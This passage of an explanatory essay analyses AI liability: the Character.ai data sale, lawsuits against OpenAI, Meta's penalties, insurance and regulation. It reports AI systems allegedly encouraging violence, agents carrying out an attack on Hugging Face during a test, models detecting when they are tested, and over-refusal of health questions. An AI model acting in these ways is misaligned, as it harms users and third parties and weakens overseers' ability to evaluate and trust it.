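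The bankruptcy also put private conversations up for sale. The original plan covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to IBTimes UK's *Bankrupt Character.AI Plans to Auction Off Children's Chats About Suicide and Self-Harm*. Forty-two attorneys general objected, and Character.ai now says the buyer won't get minors' accounts or data. Jones (2026), in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, wants the court to pause the sale until it knows whether the company built its models from data it had no right to use.

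State attorneys general asked on 3 December for a week's delay to the hearing on Character.AI's Chapter 11 sales, according to *State AGs Seek Delay Of Character.AI's Ch. 11 Sale Hearing* (Geoghegan, 2026). A start-up that sells personal assistants could leave behind even more sensitive records, because it may hold years of its customers' mail.

### When the victim never used the chatbot

Several lawsuits against OpenAI concern harm to people who had no dealings with the company. One involves a man who killed his mother and then himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause the case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In another, a woman says ChatGPT encouraged the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman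 planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI knew more in the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026. It had closed her account the previous June for violent content but hadn't told the police, because it judged that she posed no "imminent and credible" risk. She opened a second account. The province of British Columbia, a school district and others are suing OpenAI. On 3 December a judge rejected the company's request to keep most of her conversations secret, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026).

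After the shooting, OpenAI loosened its criteria for contacting the police and told Canadian ministers that it would now report such an account. Ministers had demanded an explanation within days, so political pressure changed this policy before any court did.

If courts decide that AI companies must warn potential victims, strangers will be better protected but users will have less privacy. Suppose a company flags 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, and ten of their owners would go on to attack someone. If the company reports every account to the police, it will report 9,999 harmless people for each dangerous one. A company that has to pay only when it fails to report someone dangerous has a reason to report too many people.

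### Meta's penalties as a test of deterrence

Social media companies have faced similar lawsuits for longer, so Meta is a useful test of whether large penalties change a company's behaviour. In August 2026 it agreed with 52 attorneys general to pay up to $18.59 billion to settle claims about teenagers' mental health. Meta recorded a $9.89 billion charge for the settlement in its third quarter, which cut its operating income from $22.88 billion to $12.99 billion.

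On 21 October, the day Meta published those results, a judge in New Mexico ordered it to pay another $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy. He counted nearly 44 million violations, according to TheWrap, so the order comes to about $570 per violation. KSAT reported that Meta's shares closed up 0.5% and rose another 2.9% after hours.

One day's share price is weak evidence that investors don't care about penalties. Meta published other news the same day. Its revenue was $1.3 billion above analysts' expectations, and Zuckerberg announced that Muse had 10 million accounts. Without the penalty, the shares might have risen further.

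Investors may also have expected part of the cost. In April 2019 Facebook told them to expect a privacy fine of $3 billion to $5 billion. When newspapers reported in July that the fine would be about $5 billion, Facebook's shares rose.

The New Mexico penalty isn't final either, because Meta has said it will appeal (Geo News, *Meta settles with teen during trial testing claims social media caused depression*, 2026). If investors gave the $25 billion a 50% chance of surviving, they would count it as $12.5 billion. That was about 0.7% of Meta's value of roughly $1.8 trillion, and its shares can easily move that much on an ordinary day.

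The delay between the conduct and the payment is better evidence that the deterrent is weak. Two teenagers, aged 16 and 18, whose cases were due for trial in October say they joined the platforms at about nine. Meta will pay the settlement with the states over ten years. Suppose it pays in equal yearly amounts, the first payment comes seven years after the conduct, and executives discount future money at 10% a year. The $18.59 billion would have been worth about $6.4 billion to them at the time of the conduct, or about $3.2 billion if they thought there was only a 50% chance of ever having to pay. An executive who expected to leave within five years might have ignored it altogether.

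Meta had to change its products, and agreed to take steps to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram and to put teenagers in restricted accounts. It then asked YouTube and TikTok, in an open letter, to adopt the same measures. A company that has to follow a costly rule would rather its rivals followed it too, which is one reason a penalty against one company can lead to support for wider rules.

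It is harder to tell whether the penalties made Meta more careful with AI. The company developed Muse while these cases were under way, delayed it for several months and limited it to adults, but still released it with known weaknesses. Investors don't appear to be pressing Meta on the subject. TheWrap noted that the New Mexico penalty didn't come up on the earnings call and that the social media trials got only a brief mention. Unhappy shareholders can sell, but they can't outvote Zuckerberg, and Meta plans to issue a new class of non-voting shares.

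### Could insurers do better?

An insurer could demand precautions that customers would not think to ask for. Suppose an assistant's seller would pay $3 million a year for insurance, or $1 million if outside experts have tested the assistant's defences against prompt injection. The lower premium gives the seller a reason to arrange the test even if no customer knows what prompt injection is. In the 19th century, the Hartford Steam Boiler company inspected the boilers it insured and refused to cover dangerous ones.

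So far AI companies have had trouble getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one source said the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were both considering setting aside investors' money for future claims. A month later the newspaper reported that several large US insurers had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies.

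Insurers have few past losses to base premiums on. They also worry about many claims arriving together. If 1,000 companies each have an independent 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $10 million, and will rarely face more than 20. If all 1,000 instead use the same model, and there is a 1% chance a year that one fault in it affects them all, the average cost is still $10 million a year, but the insurer owes $1 billion in a year when the fault occurs.

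When an insurer excludes AI, the seller bears the risk itself, which may make a large company more careful. A start-up with little money has less to lose. Some specialist insurers have begun to cover AI agents that pass their tests, but there is little sign yet that insurance has changed how the big companies release assistants.

### Rules that could move costs to sellers

| Rule | What it could cost the seller | What it leaves out |
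|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive, for products sold after 9 December 2026 | Compensation for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed data | Privacy violations and purely financial losses |
| California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026 | Actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Software used only for work or customer service; harm to non-users |
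| EU fines on general-purpose AI models, since August 2026 | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Compensation for victims; most faults in a finished assistant |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Anything that happens before then; compensation |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Possibly orders to change products, and fines for breaking them | Usually, fines for a first offence |
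| White House accord of September 2026 | The cost of internal controls and an outside auditor | Any legal penalty |

The European directive settles one of the questions in the Raine case by stating that software is a product. It also helps people who can't see inside a model, because a court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume a defect if the technology makes one excessively hard to prove. But it doesn't cover many of the harms that assistants cause. If Muse books an unwanted holiday, the loss is purely financial, and the user would have to rely on contract or consumer law. If it reads a friend's diagnosis aloud, the harm is to privacy, and the friend would have to rely on data protection law.

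The directive lets an injured person sue the maker of a faulty component as well as the maker of the finished product, so a company that only supplies the AI model can also be sued. In Tsoy's economic model of AI suppliers, it makes little difference which company is liable, because a supplier that has to pay for accidents can charge a higher fee, and a seller that has to pay can demand a lower one.

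California passed its law partly because of the cases against Character.ai, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai’s assets* (2026). It requires companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to suicidal users and to remind minors at least every three hours to take a break. Users can sue, and 100,000 violations at $1,000 each would cost a company $100 million in damages. The law applies to chatbots that can meet a person's social needs, so it isn't obvious whether it covers an assistant like Dots, which mostly runs errands but also chats.

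The EU can fine a model developer up to 3% of its annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On its 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion, OpenAI could have faced a fine of up to about $392 million. For a company with turnover below €500 million, the maximum is €15 million. The fines cover breaches of duties such as documenting a model and, for the most capable models, assessing severe risks. A developer could meet all of these duties and still supply an assistant that recommends the wrong product.

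American regulators have moved more slowly. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.ai, to explain how they make money from companion chatbots and test them for harm to children. A year later an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating the wider industry, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency generally can't fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice. It first obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it, which is why Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019.

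Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump on 29 September. They promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Nobody can enforce the accord in court, but if a company falsely tells the public that auditors check its work, the commission could treat the claim as deception.

### What tougher rules might cost

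Small companies would struggle most with the fixed costs of tougher rules, as they would with Amodei's evaluators. One option is to exempt them, and California's frontier AI law applies its strictest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. But small companies can also do serious damage. Character.ai had more than 20 million monthly users when it went bankrupt, and OpenClaw began as one man's project.

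Strict rules can also keep useful products from people who need them. OpenAI says more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week. A ban on advice about prescriptions might have saved Bowen Wan, but it would also stop someone from checking at midnight whether two common medicines are safe together. Companies that have to pay for bad answers and earn nothing extra for good ones may refuse too many questions. A narrower rule could forbid an assistant to plan how someone stops a prescribed medicine but still let it explain the leaflet.

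Liability works worst for harms larger than a company could pay for. The economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 paper. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $500 billion of damage. Society's expected loss is $5 billion. The company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $500 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Larger court awards wouldn't help, because the company couldn't pay them.

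Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. US nuclear operators must buy about $500 million of cover for each plant. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion, so each has a reason to care how careful the others are. But $16 billion is far less than the hundreds of billions that Amodei fears a swarm of agents could cost.

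Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed another approach in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system does limited harm in a way that could easily have been catastrophic, courts would add punitive damages for the risk the company took. The attack on Hugging Face might be such a case. The company would pay long before a disaster, while it still could. But courts would have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, and two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred.

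Mandatory testing before release doesn't depend on how much money a company has, because a company can't sell a product that fails. It can also prevent harm that no payment would repair, such as a death. But a pass is less reassuring now that models often detect when they are being tested. A rule that applies only to public releases would also not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test.
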